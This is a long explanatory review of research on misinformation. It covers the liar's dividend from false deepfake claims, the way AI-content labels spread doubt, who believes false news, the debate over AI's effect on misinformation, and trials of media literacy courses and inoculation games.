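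When participants had read about the scandal, a statement appealing to uncertainty raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations on average, and one blaming opponents raised it by 0.21. In the first experiment, the share of people who said they would not support the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. The statements also raised support among some people from the other party.

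Against video, the same claims failed to raise support in three of four comparisons. The exception was blaming opponents in November 2022, which raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. By then only 8% of participants had never heard of deepfakes, down from 22% in February 2021, so greater awareness may have made the lie more believable. The experiment also took place just after an election, when people may have been more willing to side with their party.

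It is less clear that this dividend depends on fake news or AI. One of the experiments compared the appeal to uncertainty with an apology and with a plain denial that didn't mention misinformation. The appeal to uncertainty won more support than the apology, but its small lead over the plain denial could be due to chance (p = 0.167). Some of the dividend may therefore come from denying the story, whether or not the politician mentions misinformation.

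Trust in the media was no lower than among people who saw no response. It was lower than among people who saw an apology, perhaps because a politician who apologises confirms that the reporters were right.

Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, thought it was too early to conclude that politicians can't benefit from falsely calling a real video fake. In early 2024, they showed 182 people in a German-language sample, most of them students, a genuine clip of one of two American politicians slurring a speech, with the claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a false statement that the video was a deepfake. Those who read the deepfake claim rated the two politicians' leadership ability at 4.4 and 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with about 3.0 for both among those who read the apology. They were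 also more inclined to think the video had been manipulated. Trust in the media did not differ between the groups.

This is a large effect, but the comparison may overstate how much lying helps. Apologising for being drunk at work is an admission, which could itself lower a politician's rating. Without a group that saw no response, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from the lie helping and how much from the apology hurting. The ratings of the video are more worrying. Even after one politician had apologised for what the genuine footage showed, participants rated the clip 4.1 on average, where 4 meant "undecided" about whether it was manipulated.

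### Labels and the doubt they can spread

Toff and Simon (2023) note that worries about AI in newsrooms have led to calls for labels on AI-generated news. Readers learn from such a label how an article was produced, but not whether it is accurate. If they take the label as a warning, they will believe true articles less as well as false ones. In signal detection terms, they would become more reluctant to judge any article true (c would rise) without getting better at telling true from false (d′ would stay the same). A label that marks a claim as false avoids this problem, but someone has to check the claim first.

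Labels can also affect how people judge unlabelled items. In *Seeing Is Not Believing*, Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026) showed 100 people videos in two phases. One group began with AI-generated videos and the other with human-made ones, and then both groups watched human-made videos. Although the researchers clearly disclosed which videos were AI-generated, people who had seen them still reported more doubt about the genuine videos that followed and less confidence in their own judgement.

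Some of that doubt is reasonable, since these people had just learned how realistic AI video can be. The study can't show whether the doubt made them better or worse judges, because the second phase contained only genuine videos. Similarly, the liar's dividend experiments show that people doubted real evidence, but not whether they would also have been quicker to reject a deepfake.

### A newspaper that made its readers doubt

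Most experiments on doubt end with a questionnaire, but Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, also recorded what people did in the following months. They worked with *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a respected Munich daily with about 285,000 online subscribers. Between 25 February and 9 March 2025, the newspaper invited subscribers by email, and a small share of website visitors through a pop-up, to take a short quiz. Of the 17,199 people who took it, 16,195 were subscribers.

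Participants got one of two quizzes at random. About half saw three pairs of pictures, each with one real photograph and one AI-generated picture, and had to say whether AI had made the left one, the right one, both or neither. The others saw pairs of real photographs and had to say which countries they were taken in.

Readers got 28% of the answers right on the AI quiz, where random guessing among the four options would get 25%. More than a third got none right, and only about 2% got all three. On the geography quiz, readers got 88% right.

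Immediately afterwards, readers who had taken the AI quiz were 0.31 standard deviations more concerned about misinformation. They also trusted every outlet and platform in the survey slightly less, by about 0.05 standard deviations overall. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025) gave this figure as 0.1 in an earlier version of the paper, but the change is tiny either way. On a scale from 0 to 3, trust in *Süddeutsche Zeitung* was 2.91 among readers who took the geography quiz, and the AI quiz lowered it by about 0.02.

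Yet people who took the AI quiz went on to read the newspaper more. Campante and colleagues matched about 6,000 of the participants to their reading records. In the three days after the quiz, daily visits rose by 2.5% more in this group than among the others. Averaged over two weeks, the difference was about 1.5%. The difference came from people who already read the newspaper heavily, while light readers did not change their habits.

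Fewer of them cancelled, too. After five months, the share still subscribing was 1.1 percentage points higher in the AI group than in the comparison group. Because only about 4% of the comparison group had left by then, that is roughly a third fewer cancellations. The difference is only about 35 people among the 3,000 or so in the AI group, but the researchers put the newspaper's extra revenue at €456,000 a year.

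The AI quiz was much harder than the geography quiz, and people who have just failed a test may behave differently for reasons unconnected with AI. Two findings largely answer this objection. Campante and colleagues found similar results when they compared the AI group with people who had taken no quiz, and in the geography group, people who found the quiz hard behaved no differently from those who found it easy.

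A bigger limitation is that nearly all the readers were paying subscribers who rated their trust in the paper close to the maximum, and the paper itself was showing them how easily pictures can deceive. Someone who gets the same lesson from a stranger's post, and has no newspaper they trust, may just believe less. The rise in concern may not last either. In a follow-up survey of 1,683 people in February 2026, the quiz had no detectable effect on concern.

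Campante and colleagues explain their results with a simple model. Fakes make every news source less reliable, but a careful outlet can filter out some of them, so its advantage over other outlets grows even as people trust it slightly less. If the model is right, surveys of trust can mislead. The readers reported slightly less trust in everything from TikTok to public television, which looks like general cynicism, but their visits showed that they relied more on a good source. The low trust in news that the Reuters Institute recorded in 2026 therefore doesn't prove that people are abandoning reliable outlets.

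### When suspicion pays

Growing suspicion is a gain in literacy only if people get better at telling real from fake (d′), not just more inclined to call things fake (c). Training can raise d′. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), analysts' d′ for AI images rose by 0.36 after training, with no significant shift in c. A rise in c alone, as in the reader whose course taught only that the media lie, can help or harm, depending on how many fakes people see.

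The table below shows this for a hypothetical viewer with a d′ of 0.66, the average in the test with everyday clips. Each figure is the number of mistakes per 100 videos, counting both real videos the viewer rejects and fakes the viewer accepts.

| Viewer | 5 fakes in 100 | 50 fakes in 100 | 80 fakes in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting (c = −0.5) | 22 | 39 | 49 |
| Neutral (c = 0) | 37 | 37 | 37 |
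| Suspicious (c = 0.5) | 55 | 39 | 28 |

All three viewers are equally skilled. Suspicion helps only where most items are fake, as may be the case in some parts of social media. Where fakes are rare, the suspicious viewer makes more than twice as many mistakes as the trusting one. Most people's news is probably closer to the left-hand column, since research cited in *Echoes of Doubt* suggests that people meet misinformation less often than commonly assumed. Some mistakes are also more serious than others, since believing a fake evacuation order can do more harm than doubting several genuine videos of traffic jams.

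Most readers of ordinary news are worse off if they become more suspicious (a shift in c) without getting better at telling real news from fake (a higher d′). There is little evidence that this ability is improving on its own, and tests of AI images and video do not yet show a general rise in disbelief.

But doubtful viewers can also check other sources, which these scores don't measure. Suspicion is most likely to help when it leads to such checks, because an outlet's record is often a better guide than how a picture looks. The *Süddeutsche Zeitung* readers had a source to turn to. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Keyrouz, 2026) describes students in Lebanon who were less sure that they had one. All 36 students surveyed said that in the previous three months they had come across content they suspected was false, manipulated or AI-generated. Asked what they usually do about such content,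 64% chose ignoring it and 17% chose reporting it.

Some of the students could describe ways to check a suspicious post, but in four longer interviews Keyrouz also found students unsure what to trust and whether reporting a post would make any difference. The survey is far too small to represent Lebanese students, and nobody checked whether the posts they suspected were really fake. Ignoring a fake post does no harm and keeps it from spreading. But if some of the posts were genuine, the students who scrolled past them missed real news without knowing it.

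## Who believes false news, and how much does literacy explain?

People who know how news works are better at telling true headlines from false ones, but the link is modest. People, including those who reason well, are also more likely to believe headlines that support their political side or that they have seen before. If AI weakens people's news literacy, they will probably believe more false news.

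### Who judges well

In *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024) pooled 256,337 answers that 11,561 Americans gave in 31 headline experiments. Because they had the individual answers, they could separate sensitivity (how well people tell true headlines from false ones) from response bias (a general tendency to judge headlines true or false). Participants were right 68% of the time and had no overall response bias.

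| | Ability to tell true from false | Tendency to believe |
|---|---|---|
| Better at analytical thinking | +0.66 | −0.19 |
| Older | +0.38 | −0.19 |
| More educated | +0.07 (could be zero) | +0.10 |
| Republican, compared with Democrat | −0.42 | +0.12 |
| Headline fits the reader's politics | +0.10 (could be zero) | +0.29 |
| Headline seems familiar | +0.16 (could be zero) | +1.03 |

On the same scale, the average participant's ability was 1.19. The sizes are only roughly comparable, because party is measured as a difference between two groups and age is measured along a range. The familiarity figures come from a separate analysis of six of the experiments.

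The strongest predictor of how well people told true news from false was analytical thinking, which researchers tested with puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem. Years of schooling made little or no difference, and more educated people were slightly more inclined to believe news whether it was true or false. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), which studied paid online workers, also found no significant link between their judgements and their education or income, and only a weak link between discernment and analytical thinking.

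Older people judged headlines better than younger people did, which is also surprising because they tend to be less comfortable online, and earlier studies found that they visit more unreliable websites and share more false news. Sultan and colleagues suggest that older people may draw on knowledge built up over a lifetime, but warn that those who take part in online studies are probably more digitally skilled than others their age.

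The age result also complicates any comparison of chatbot users with everyone else. Young adults use chatbots for news the most, and they were already worse at judging headlines before chatbots became common.

The party gap is large but depends partly on the headlines. *Democrats are better than Republicans at discerning true and false news* used a main set of headlines in which more of the false news favoured Republicans, which would have given them more chances to be taken in. The gap remained with a balanced set. Sultan and colleagues left out people who support neither party, so their result doesn't cover a sizeable part of the American public.

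Participants also did better when the headline came with its source (+0.44), although experiments that showed sources may have differed in other ways. Readers lose that clue when an AI summary's sources are missing or useless.

### Which kind of literacy counts

Education is a poor measure of media literacy, since many people leave university without learning how a newsroom works. In *Does Media Literacy Help Identification of Fake News*, Jones-Jang, Mortensen and Liu (2021) directly measured four literacies in a sample of American adults: media, information, news and digital. Only information literacy predicted who recognised fake news stories. That measure covered finding reliable information, searching databases and telling opinion from fact.

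The other three may still be useful. Jones-Jang and colleagues themselves question the common practice of asking people to rate their own literacy. Someone who has never tried to trace a story to its origin may sincerely report being good at it, while an experienced editor may give a lower rating. If the ratings are mostly noise, they will predict little, even if the underlying skill is useful.

Sirlin, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Digital literacy is associated with more discerning accuracy judgments*, did find a link between digital literacy and the ability to tell true news from false. In late 2020 they showed 1,341 Americans true and false posts about politics and COVID-19. They randomly assigned participants either to judge the posts' accuracy or to say whether they would share them. They measured digital literacy by participants' familiarity with the internet and whether they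 understood how Facebook chooses the news it shows. The figures below give the strength of each link in standard deviations, adjusted for age, gender, race, education and party.

| | Telling true from false | Sharing true rather than false |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with the internet | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Knowing how Facebook chooses news | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| Knowing how news works | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| Analytical thinking | 0.21 | −0.02 |

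All four helped people judge accuracy, and knowledge of how news works helped slightly more than the rest. Squaring each figure gives a rough estimate of how much of the variation between people that factor could explain on its own, which is about 8% for news knowledge and 5% for familiarity with the internet. Some of the remaining variation is chance, because short tests are noisy, but other causes could explain much of it.

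None of the links with sharing was clearly different from zero. People said they would share 40% of the true posts and 36% of the false ones, so they hardly distinguished between them. News knowledge had a stronger link (0.15) with another measure, the share of a person's chosen posts that were true. The sharing decisions were hypothetical, and different people answered the two questions, so the experiment can't show anyone knowingly passing on a false story. But it suggests that better judgement may do little to improve the accuracy of what people share.

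### Twenty-one countries

Most of this evidence is American, but *The OECD Truth Quest Survey* (Lesher, Pawelec and Fogarassy, 2024) tested 40,765 people in 21 countries, using a game that looked like a social media site. Players judged claims about health, the environment and international affairs, and got 60% right on average. Finland scored highest, at 66%, and Brazil lowest, at 54%.

Education mattered a little more here than in the pooled American experiments. In most countries the least educated players did worst and the most educated did best, but the overall differences were small. The gap widened to nine percentage points for claims made up to deceive people. The two results are compatible, because Sultan and colleagues couldn't rule out a small benefit from education. Income showed a similar pattern. The gap between the richest and poorest fifths was five or six points in countries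 such as France and the United States, and less than one point in Poland and Japan.

Players over 65 scored ten points higher than the youngest players at recognising satire as false, but five points lower at recognising true claims. This fits the American finding that older people are more inclined to doubt. In the United States, adults under 35 scored 53%, the lowest of any age group in any country, while those over 45 scored 61%.

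Players' confidence did not predict their skill. Those who felt confident about spotting false content scored 61%, and the others scored 60%. Young people were much more confident than older people but no better at the task. This is a problem for any remedy that relies on people noticing when they need help, including a chatbot they have to decide to ask.

People who trusted news on social media a lot scored 54%, compared with 62% for those who trusted it little or not at all. Countries where more people get news from social media also scored lower. People who judge poorly may simply be more willing to trust news on social media, so these results don't establish that social media makes people worse judges.

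### Other reasons for believing false news

Literacy competes with several other explanations, and some of them have stronger evidence.

One explanation is inattention: people have the skill to judge news but don't think to use it. In an experiment with 1,015 people, Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2019) found that participants rated true headlines as much more accurate than false ones, but their willingness to share did not follow those ratings. Sirlin and colleagues cite a later experiment in which getting people to think about accuracy improved what they would share as much as a short literacy lesson did. Inattention explains careless sharing better than it explains belief, because accuracy tests direct people's attention to accuracy and they still get about a third of the headlines wrong.

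Pennycook and the psychologist David Rand have also argued that people believe false news because they don't reason enough. The link with analytical thinking supports this, as does experimental evidence. In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, people who had to hurry became worse at telling true news from false without becoming more inclined to believe news in general. Of the proposed causes, too little reasoning is the one AI could most plausibly make worse, by doing people's thinking for them.

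Political loyalty affects what people are willing to believe more than how well they tell true from false. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a 2025 statement from the American Psychological Association, describes studies in which Americans more readily believed false stories that criticised the other party, and people in Ireland more often reported remembering invented scandals that hurt the other side. Careful reasoning may not remove this bias. Sultan and colleagues found that analytical thinkers were slightly more inclined to believe headlines that suited their politics, though they advise caution because the effect was small and some large studies have failed to find it.

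Distrust of institutions affects what information people look for. Someone who thinks the health ministry lies has a reason to prefer a website that contradicts it, and in a country where the ministry is corrupt, that suspicion has some basis. *Misinformation reloaded* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) notes that conspiracy theories are more popular in more corrupt countries, although people everywhere can find them online. A course on checking sources won't do much for a reader who has rejected every source the teacher would recommend.

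In the pooled experiments, people were also far more likely to believe headlines that seemed familiar, whether true or false. People may call a headline familiar because it matches what they already believe, which would exaggerate the effect of familiarity. But experiments that deliberately repeat statements find the same effect, even among people with high cognitive ability and people who already know the right answer. Repetition may also explain some apparent political loyalty, since people have usually heard the stories that suit their own side before.

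### Would more literacy help?

Suppose the reader of the sweetener story has followed the news closely for years. That reader has learned how newspapers work and has also seen a dozen scares about sweeteners come and go. The reader would do well on a quiz about journalism and would rightly doubt the headline, but the doubt might come entirely from remembering the earlier scares. Teaching other people how newspapers work would not give them those memories. Sirlin and colleagues adjusted for education and party, but not for interest in news.

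Some of the link between literacy and discernment could also reflect how much effort people put into the survey. People who click through without reading will do badly on both the literacy quiz and the headlines. Sultan and colleagues found that participants recruited through MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, outscored those from the survey supplier Lucid by 0.60, a gap nearly as large as the effect of analytical thinking. They suggest that engagement may be part of the reason.

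Even if literacy caused the whole difference, the effect would be limited. The figure for news knowledge implies that a course raising such knowledge by half a standard deviation would improve discernment by about 0.15 standard deviations. If years of reading AI summaries lowered people's news knowledge by the same amount, their discernment would fall by about 0.15 standard deviations, which would be hard to notice in one person but could matter across a country. Only trials that teach some people and not others can show how much of the link is causal.

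### How much false news do people see?

Weak judgement does little harm to someone who rarely sees false news. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed studies of what people view online and concluded that most people see very little false news. Around the 2016 American election, untrustworthy websites received 5.9% of Americans' visits to news sites. From 2017 to 2021, they made up 0.1% to 4.4% of web traffic in studies of the United States, Britain, France and Germany. Americans guess that 65% of the news they see on social media is misinformation.

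A small minority of people sees most false news. On Twitter, 1% of users accounted for 80% of exposures to links from dubious sites during and just after the 2016 campaign, about 400 times as many per person as other users. These people mostly have strong views and seek the material out, so a lack of skill doesn't seem to be their main problem.

Simon, Altay and Mercier used this evidence to argue that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. In their view, demand, rather than supply, limits how much false news people consume. The internet already held more free false stories than anyone could read, and people who wanted them could easily find them. Producing more would change little because people would have no more time to read them.

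They also argued that more convincing fakes would make little difference, because a crude fake or a real photograph with a false caption already works for people who want to believe it. AI could improve reliable news too. If false news is 1% to 5% of what people see, there is about 20 to 100 times as much reliable news, so AI would have to increase the appeal of false news 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news for false news to outweigh reliable news. They also noted that AI makes it cheaper to write messages tailored to each person but doesn't reduce the cost of delivering them, and that the evidence that tailoring persuades people was weak.

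Simon and Altay returned to the argument in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), after the 2024 elections. The predicted disaster had not happened, and they thought politicians' willingness to lie had mattered far more than AI. They acknowledged that AI content could have more influence on subjects where little other information exists.

### Replies to the sceptics

Critics of the low estimates say that small averages can hide serious harm. According to Scientific American, *Nature* published the review by Budak and colleagues in the same issue as a commentary calling misinformation a bigger threat to democracy than people think. Berger (2024) objects that the review refutes only three very specific claims. Budak and colleagues themselves place the greatest risk among the few people who see the most false content, and say that harm may be worse outside the United States and Western Europe, where there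 is little data. Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, accept that AI caused no catastrophe in 2024 but warn against mistaking that for stability.

Most of the estimates also miss much of what people see inside phone apps, because they count visits to websites with a bad reputation. They wouldn't include a fake video in a feed or a wrong answer from a chatbot. The argument about demand fails for chatbot errors, because someone who asks a search engine how many people died in an earthquake wants the right number. Simon, Altay and Mercier set aside the mistakes AI makes for well-meaning users because they saw no clear way for these to spread widely. That was reasonable in 2023, but AI answers have since become common in search engines.

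Evidence since 2025 supports part of the sceptics' case about deliberate fakes. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) collected more than 150,000 cases in which volunteers on X wrote a note calling a post with an image or video misleading. Real material with a false description was still most common, making up 60% of the images and 76% of the videos. AI generated 16% of the images and 13% of the videos. These shares were rising, and they jumped after the release of popular new generators.

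AI-generated images were also about 1.6 times as common among the most popular 1% of misleading image posts as among all misleading image posts. For AI-generated videos, the ratio was 1.25. This counts against the idea that AI fakes would go unnoticed among older ones. But most responses were likes, which can express amusement as easily as belief. The figures also cover only posts that volunteers had flagged, so they can't show whether people now see more false news in total.

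British fact-checkers have seen the same rise. Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* that suspected or confirmed AI content featured in 24% of Full Fact's checks between January 2025 and March 2026. The share would have been 8% a year earlier. They examined 112 such checks and judged that 66 of the items had little or no potential to cause specific harm, in 24 cases because too few people believed them. The other 46 could have contributed to harms such as fraud, abuse or public disorder. The items that fact-checkers choose to check are not a representative sample of everything online, and the fact-checkers were certain that AI was involved in only 33 of the 112 cases.

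False news can also combine AI with older methods of deception. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) traces a clip of a huge explosion to YouTube, where its maker had labelled it as AI. Others reshared it on TikTok and elsewhere as real footage from Iran. A reader could have caught the deception by looking for the original.

The evidence that AI has changed what false news looks like is clearer than the evidence that it has changed how much of it people believe. The sceptics were right that a larger supply of false news wouldn't cause a collapse by itself, but they were probably too quick to say that AI could have very little effect.

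### Do weaker readers gain or lose from AI?

People who judge news poorly have less knowledge to check an AI's answers against, so they probably accept more of its mistakes. Simon, Altay and Mercier dismiss most of the other fears, but they expect some AI tools to mislead people with low online literacy.

Results from Truth Quest hint that attitudes to AI matter as well as skill. At the end of the game, players saw one more true claim written by a person, sometimes with a label attributing it to AI. Among players who thought AI would improve their lives, 59% correctly accepted the labelled claim, compared with 52% of those who did not. The two groups had scored equally well in the rest of the game. Every labelled claim was true, so the result shows only that the optimists were more willing to believe it, although Lesher and colleagues describe them as better at identifying labelled content.

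Whether AI narrows the gap between strong and weak readers depends on how often it is right and on which readers notice its mistakes. In the invented example below, the weaker reader accepts 80% of the AI's answers, right or wrong. The stronger reader accepts 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. When they reject an answer, both use their own judgement.

| Stories judged correctly | Without AI | AI right 90% of the time | AI right 50% of the time |
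|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker reader | 55% | 83% | 51% |
| Stronger reader | 75% | 93% | 75% |
| Gap | 20 points | 10 points | 24 points |

A reliable AI halves the gap, even though the weaker reader uses it uncritically. The gap grows on stories that the AI often gets wrong, such as breaking news. It returns to its full size whenever the weaker reader has to judge without the AI, and would be even wider if that reader had lost practice while using it.

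Weaker readers also have to use AI for it to help them. Keen news readers are the most likely to ask chatbots about the news, so the help may go mostly to people who need it least. Less interested readers are more likely to see the AI summaries above search results. Those summaries handled false stories worse than chatbots did in the test by NPR and NewsGuard.

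## Do media literacy programmes work?

Media literacy programmes usually make people less likely to believe false news. It is less certain that they make people better at telling false news from true, because some short programmes seem mainly to make people doubt all news. The most thorough trial of a longer course, in the Indian state of Bihar, found a moderate improvement that lasted at least four months.

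*Media Literacy Interventions Improve Resilience to Misinformation* (Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the most favourable summary. It pooled 49 experiments with 81,155 participants and found that the programmes improved results by an average of 0.60 standard deviations (d = 0.60). The right-hand column below converts each figure to a rank out of 100, assuming that scores follow a bell curve. A typical person who had no lesson would rank 50th from the bottom.

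| Outcome | Effect (d) | Rank of a typical trained person among 100 untrained people |
|---|---|---|
| Believing less false news | 0.27 | 61st |
| Telling true news from false | 0.76 | 78th |
| Sharing less false news | 1.04 | 85th |
| All outcomes together | 0.60 | 73rd |

These figures look too large. In the American survey by Sirlin and colleagues, people who scored one standard deviation higher on knowledge of how news works were only about 0.29 standard deviations better at telling true posts from false ones. It would be odd if a lesson, often only a few minutes long, had an effect more than twice as large. The figure for sharing is the largest, but most studies of sharing ask people what they would share. People can easily say they would not pass on a false story, especially just after a lesson on the harm such stories do.

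Huang and colleagues also found larger effects when programmes had several sessions, when participants were college students rather than adults recruited through online job marketplaces, and when participants came from cultures less comfortable with uncertainty.

### Why the averages may be too high

Many of the media literacy interventions researchers test are very short. *Countering Misinformation Early* (Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues, 2025) lists typical examples: a tweet reminding people to be critical, which takes about a minute to read, a four-minute video and, the longest, an hour of training. Researchers also tend to test people straight afterwards, when they remember the lesson best and can guess what the researchers hope to find.

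The test used to evaluate a programme may also resemble what the programme taught. *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, by Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, describes this problem in the first evaluation of a popular online game about how people spread false news. The evaluators wrote the false headlines themselves but took the true ones from widely covered stories. Players rated the true headlines as highly reliable even before the game, so they could improve their scores just by becoming more suspicious of anything unfamiliar.

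Publication bias could push the averages up further, since journals are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect. *Combatting the Misinformation Crisis* (Droog, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 80 experiments from 67 journal articles published up to the end of 2022. Registering plans in advance makes it harder for researchers to drop an unwelcome result quietly, but they had done so for only 27.5% of the experiments. More than half of the experiments had no reported calculation of how many participants were needed. About four in five took place online, and two-thirds used participants from North America or Europe.

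Droog and colleagues found that most programmes made people better at detecting false information but had less consistent effects on their attitudes. People can know that a claim is false and still let it influence them. For example, a reader who learns that the sweetener study was done in mice may keep avoiding the sweetener.

The review also found that success depended more on what researchers measured than on the kind of lesson they gave. Droog and colleagues recorded only whether each effect was statistically significant and in which direction, so a small gain and a large one would have counted the same. This may explain the apparent conflict with Huang and colleagues' finding that several sessions work better than one.

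### The Bihar trial

Amar and colleagues avoided most of these problems in a trial in Bihar, India's poorest state. They found an effect on discernment less than half the average in the pooled experiments. They worked with Jeevika, a state government agency, in 583 villages. Only 19% of the students in the trial used the internet, and 11.5% had their own phone. False beliefs about health were common, with 55% of the comparison group believing that exorcism can cure snake bites.

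Jeevika invited students aged 13 to 18 to take a free course leading to a government certificate, and 13,592 signed up. The researchers then randomly assigned about half the villages to a media literacy course and the rest to lessons in conversational English. Students didn't know which course they would get until the first class. Both groups got similar amounts of teaching and the same reward, so that differences between them would come from what they learned.

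The four 90-minute media literacy classes ran over 14 weeks, with homework in between:

1. What false information is and what harm it does, with local examples such as doctored pictures on WhatsApp.
2. How people's own biases, and those of news organisations, affect what they believe.
3. How to judge a source, check a claim and decide whether to share it.
4. Why vaccines matter, and how to talk to relatives who spread false claims. In one exercise, a student played a parent repeating a false claim at dinner and another had to respond.

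Nearly all the examples concerned health. The average student attended three of the four classes. The results count everyone in the assigned villages, including students who missed some or all of the classes, so they show the programme's overall effect and understate its effect on those who attended.

In the weeks after the last class, interviewers questioned 12,008 of the students at home. The students rated eight health claims, half of them true. The course had covered only two of the eight. About four months after the course, interviewers phoned 2,059 randomly chosen students and one parent or guardian of each. This follow-up included political stories that had spread during India's 2024 election, after the course had ended. The table shows the difference between the two groups in standard deviations.

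| | Soon after the course | Four months later |
|---|---|---|
| Telling true health claims from false ones | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Telling true political stories from false ones | Not tested | 0.31 |
| Knowing which sources to trust | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Parents telling true health claims from false ones | Not tested | 0.27 |

Amar and colleagues estimate that the course moved a typical student from the 50th to the 61st percentile, which is modest for one student but useful across a whole state. The result for political stories is the most impressive. The course had avoided politics, so students can't have been recalling answers from class and had probably learned something general. The course also worked about equally well across income groups, castes, religions and estimated party loyalties.

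The course did less to change students' behaviour. To test this, the researchers offered them a choice between subscriptions to a newspaper and an entertainment magazine, and invited them to become "truth ambassadors" who would correct rumours in their community. The course had no overall effect on these choices. Boys became more willing to take part in such efforts but girls did not, perhaps because local customs discourage girls from confronting people in public. Students were also no better at defining terms such as "confirmation bias", although they had improved at judging claims.

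The improvement among parents is harder to explain. Parents who had attended no classes gained about as much as their children, though Amar and colleagues could establish this only for health claims. The lessons may have spread through the summary sheets and family homework that students brought home. But few students had their own phones, so some families may also have discussed the questions during the follow-up calls.

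### Did the students learn to judge, or to doubt?

Soon after the course, students were much more doubtful of false claims and slightly more doubtful of true ones. Amar and colleagues measured discernment mainly from ratings, not with sensitivity (d′) and response bias (c), so it takes some work to tell whether the course improved judgement.

Nearly everyone believed the true health claims, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that seat belts reduce injuries. When belief in true claims is close to 100%, a general rise in doubt can look like better judgement. Suppose a class accepts 97% of true claims and 50% of false ones. If the students became harder to convince (c rising by 0.33) but no better at telling true from false (d′ unchanged), they would accept about 94% of the true claims and 37% of the false ones. The gap would widen from 47 to 57 percentage points.

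The follow-up suggests that the students had learned to tell false claims from true ones, not just to doubt more. Four months later, they were still better than the comparison group at rejecting false claims, by 0.33 standard deviations for health and 0.31 for politics. Their ratings of true claims were close to the comparison group's (−0.06 for health and −0.01 for politics). A lasting rise in general doubt would probably have lowered those ratings too, unless nearly all the students were certain that the true claims were true.

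Amar and colleagues consider a little extra doubt acceptable in Bihar, where students had tended to believe almost everything they heard. They also point out that during the 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan, prominent Indian news outlets broadcast video game clips as real combat. Most participants in the experiments that Pfänder and Altay pooled were Europeans or Americans, who already erred towards doubting true news. More doubt could therefore help a student in Bihar but make a European newspaper reader's judgements worse.

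### How much do length and setting explain?

Shorter lessons in India have mostly done little. In a 2021 study, Badrinathan taught people face to face for an hour how to verify information, and found no effect. Pfänder and Altay have collected data from 818 people in that study, which is probably enough to detect an effect as large as the one in Bihar.

In 2020, Guess and colleagues tested a list of six tips for spotting false news, which takes a few minutes to read. The tips improved discernment in the United States. In India, they improved it by 0.11 standard deviations among English-speaking internet users, most of them urban, but had no effect when interviewers presented them face to face.

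The Bihar trial counts against one explanation for these failures, that poor rural communities with little internet access can't benefit from media literacy lessons. It doesn't prove that the extra hours made the difference, because the students also had classmates, homework, a certificate to earn and a trusted government agency behind the course. An organisation working with the researchers chose their 50 teachers, who included journalists, professors and fact-checkers, from 400 applicants. A different recruiter found the English teachers, so some of the difference between the two groups could come from better teaching.

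Amar and colleagues compared students by how many classes they attended. Students seemed to need at least two classes to benefit, and three to benefit on most measures. But the researchers acknowledge that keen students attend more classes and might have done better anyway. The finding that programmes with several sessions work better has a similar weakness, since longer programmes differ from short ones in other ways. A direct test would give some villages one class and others four, but the researchers lacked the money to do this.

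The tips are also more efficient than they look. A few minutes of reading produced about a third of the improvement that Bihar's students got from several hours of classes, at least among people who were online and used to reading. If the benefit lasts, a government that can reach millions of such people at almost no cost might reasonably start with tips.

The Bihar course cost about $4.84 per student. Amar and colleagues estimate that it would cost less than $1 if ordinary schoolteachers taught it, excluding set-up costs. But relying on schoolteachers could remove part of what made the course work. In 2022, surveyors who visited Bihar's public schools found only half of the enrolled children present, and teachers were often absent too. Amar and colleagues warn against assuming that the course would work as well without the same support.

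### Games that inoculate

The most studied alternative to a course is inoculation, or showing people a weakened example of a manipulation technique so that they recognise it later. The name is an analogy between false news and a virus, and the idea goes back to the psychologist William McGuire's work in the 1960s. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, made five short videos on common techniques, such as emotionally manipulative language.

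Games ask more of people. In Bad News, which more than a million people have played, the player becomes a producer of false news and tries to gain followers and credibility. The game rewards six techniques:

- discrediting opponents
- using emotional language
- turning groups against each other
- impersonating people
- spreading conspiracy theories
- trolling, or provoking outrage

Early studies reported that players rated false headlines as less reliable after playing Bad News. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed the data from five studies of Bad News and Go Viral!, a similar game about COVID-19. They found that players had generally become more likely to call any headline false, but no better at telling true headlines from false ones.

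One experiment that Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed shows how researchers could mistake general doubt for better judgement. Participants rated 18 false headlines and three true ones, but the original analysis left out the true ones. Players rated the false headlines as less reliable for up to 13 weeks, which looked like lasting protection. When Modirrousta-Galian and Higham included the true headlines, they found that players were more doubtful but no better at telling true from false. Three true headlines are too few to measure that ability well, so they could have missed a small improvement. In a second experiment with fewer repeat tests, the extra doubt had disappeared nine weeks after the game.

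Tests of media literacy programmes are fairer when they include more true items. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) reports four versions of the same experiment, each run by a team of psychology students at a Canadian university. Across the four versions, 353 participants rated 24 false and eight true posts before and after playing either Bad News or Tetris. Among those who played Bad News, belief in false posts fell by 0.58 standard deviations and belief in true posts fell by 0.51. Their ability to tell true posts from false ones did not change.

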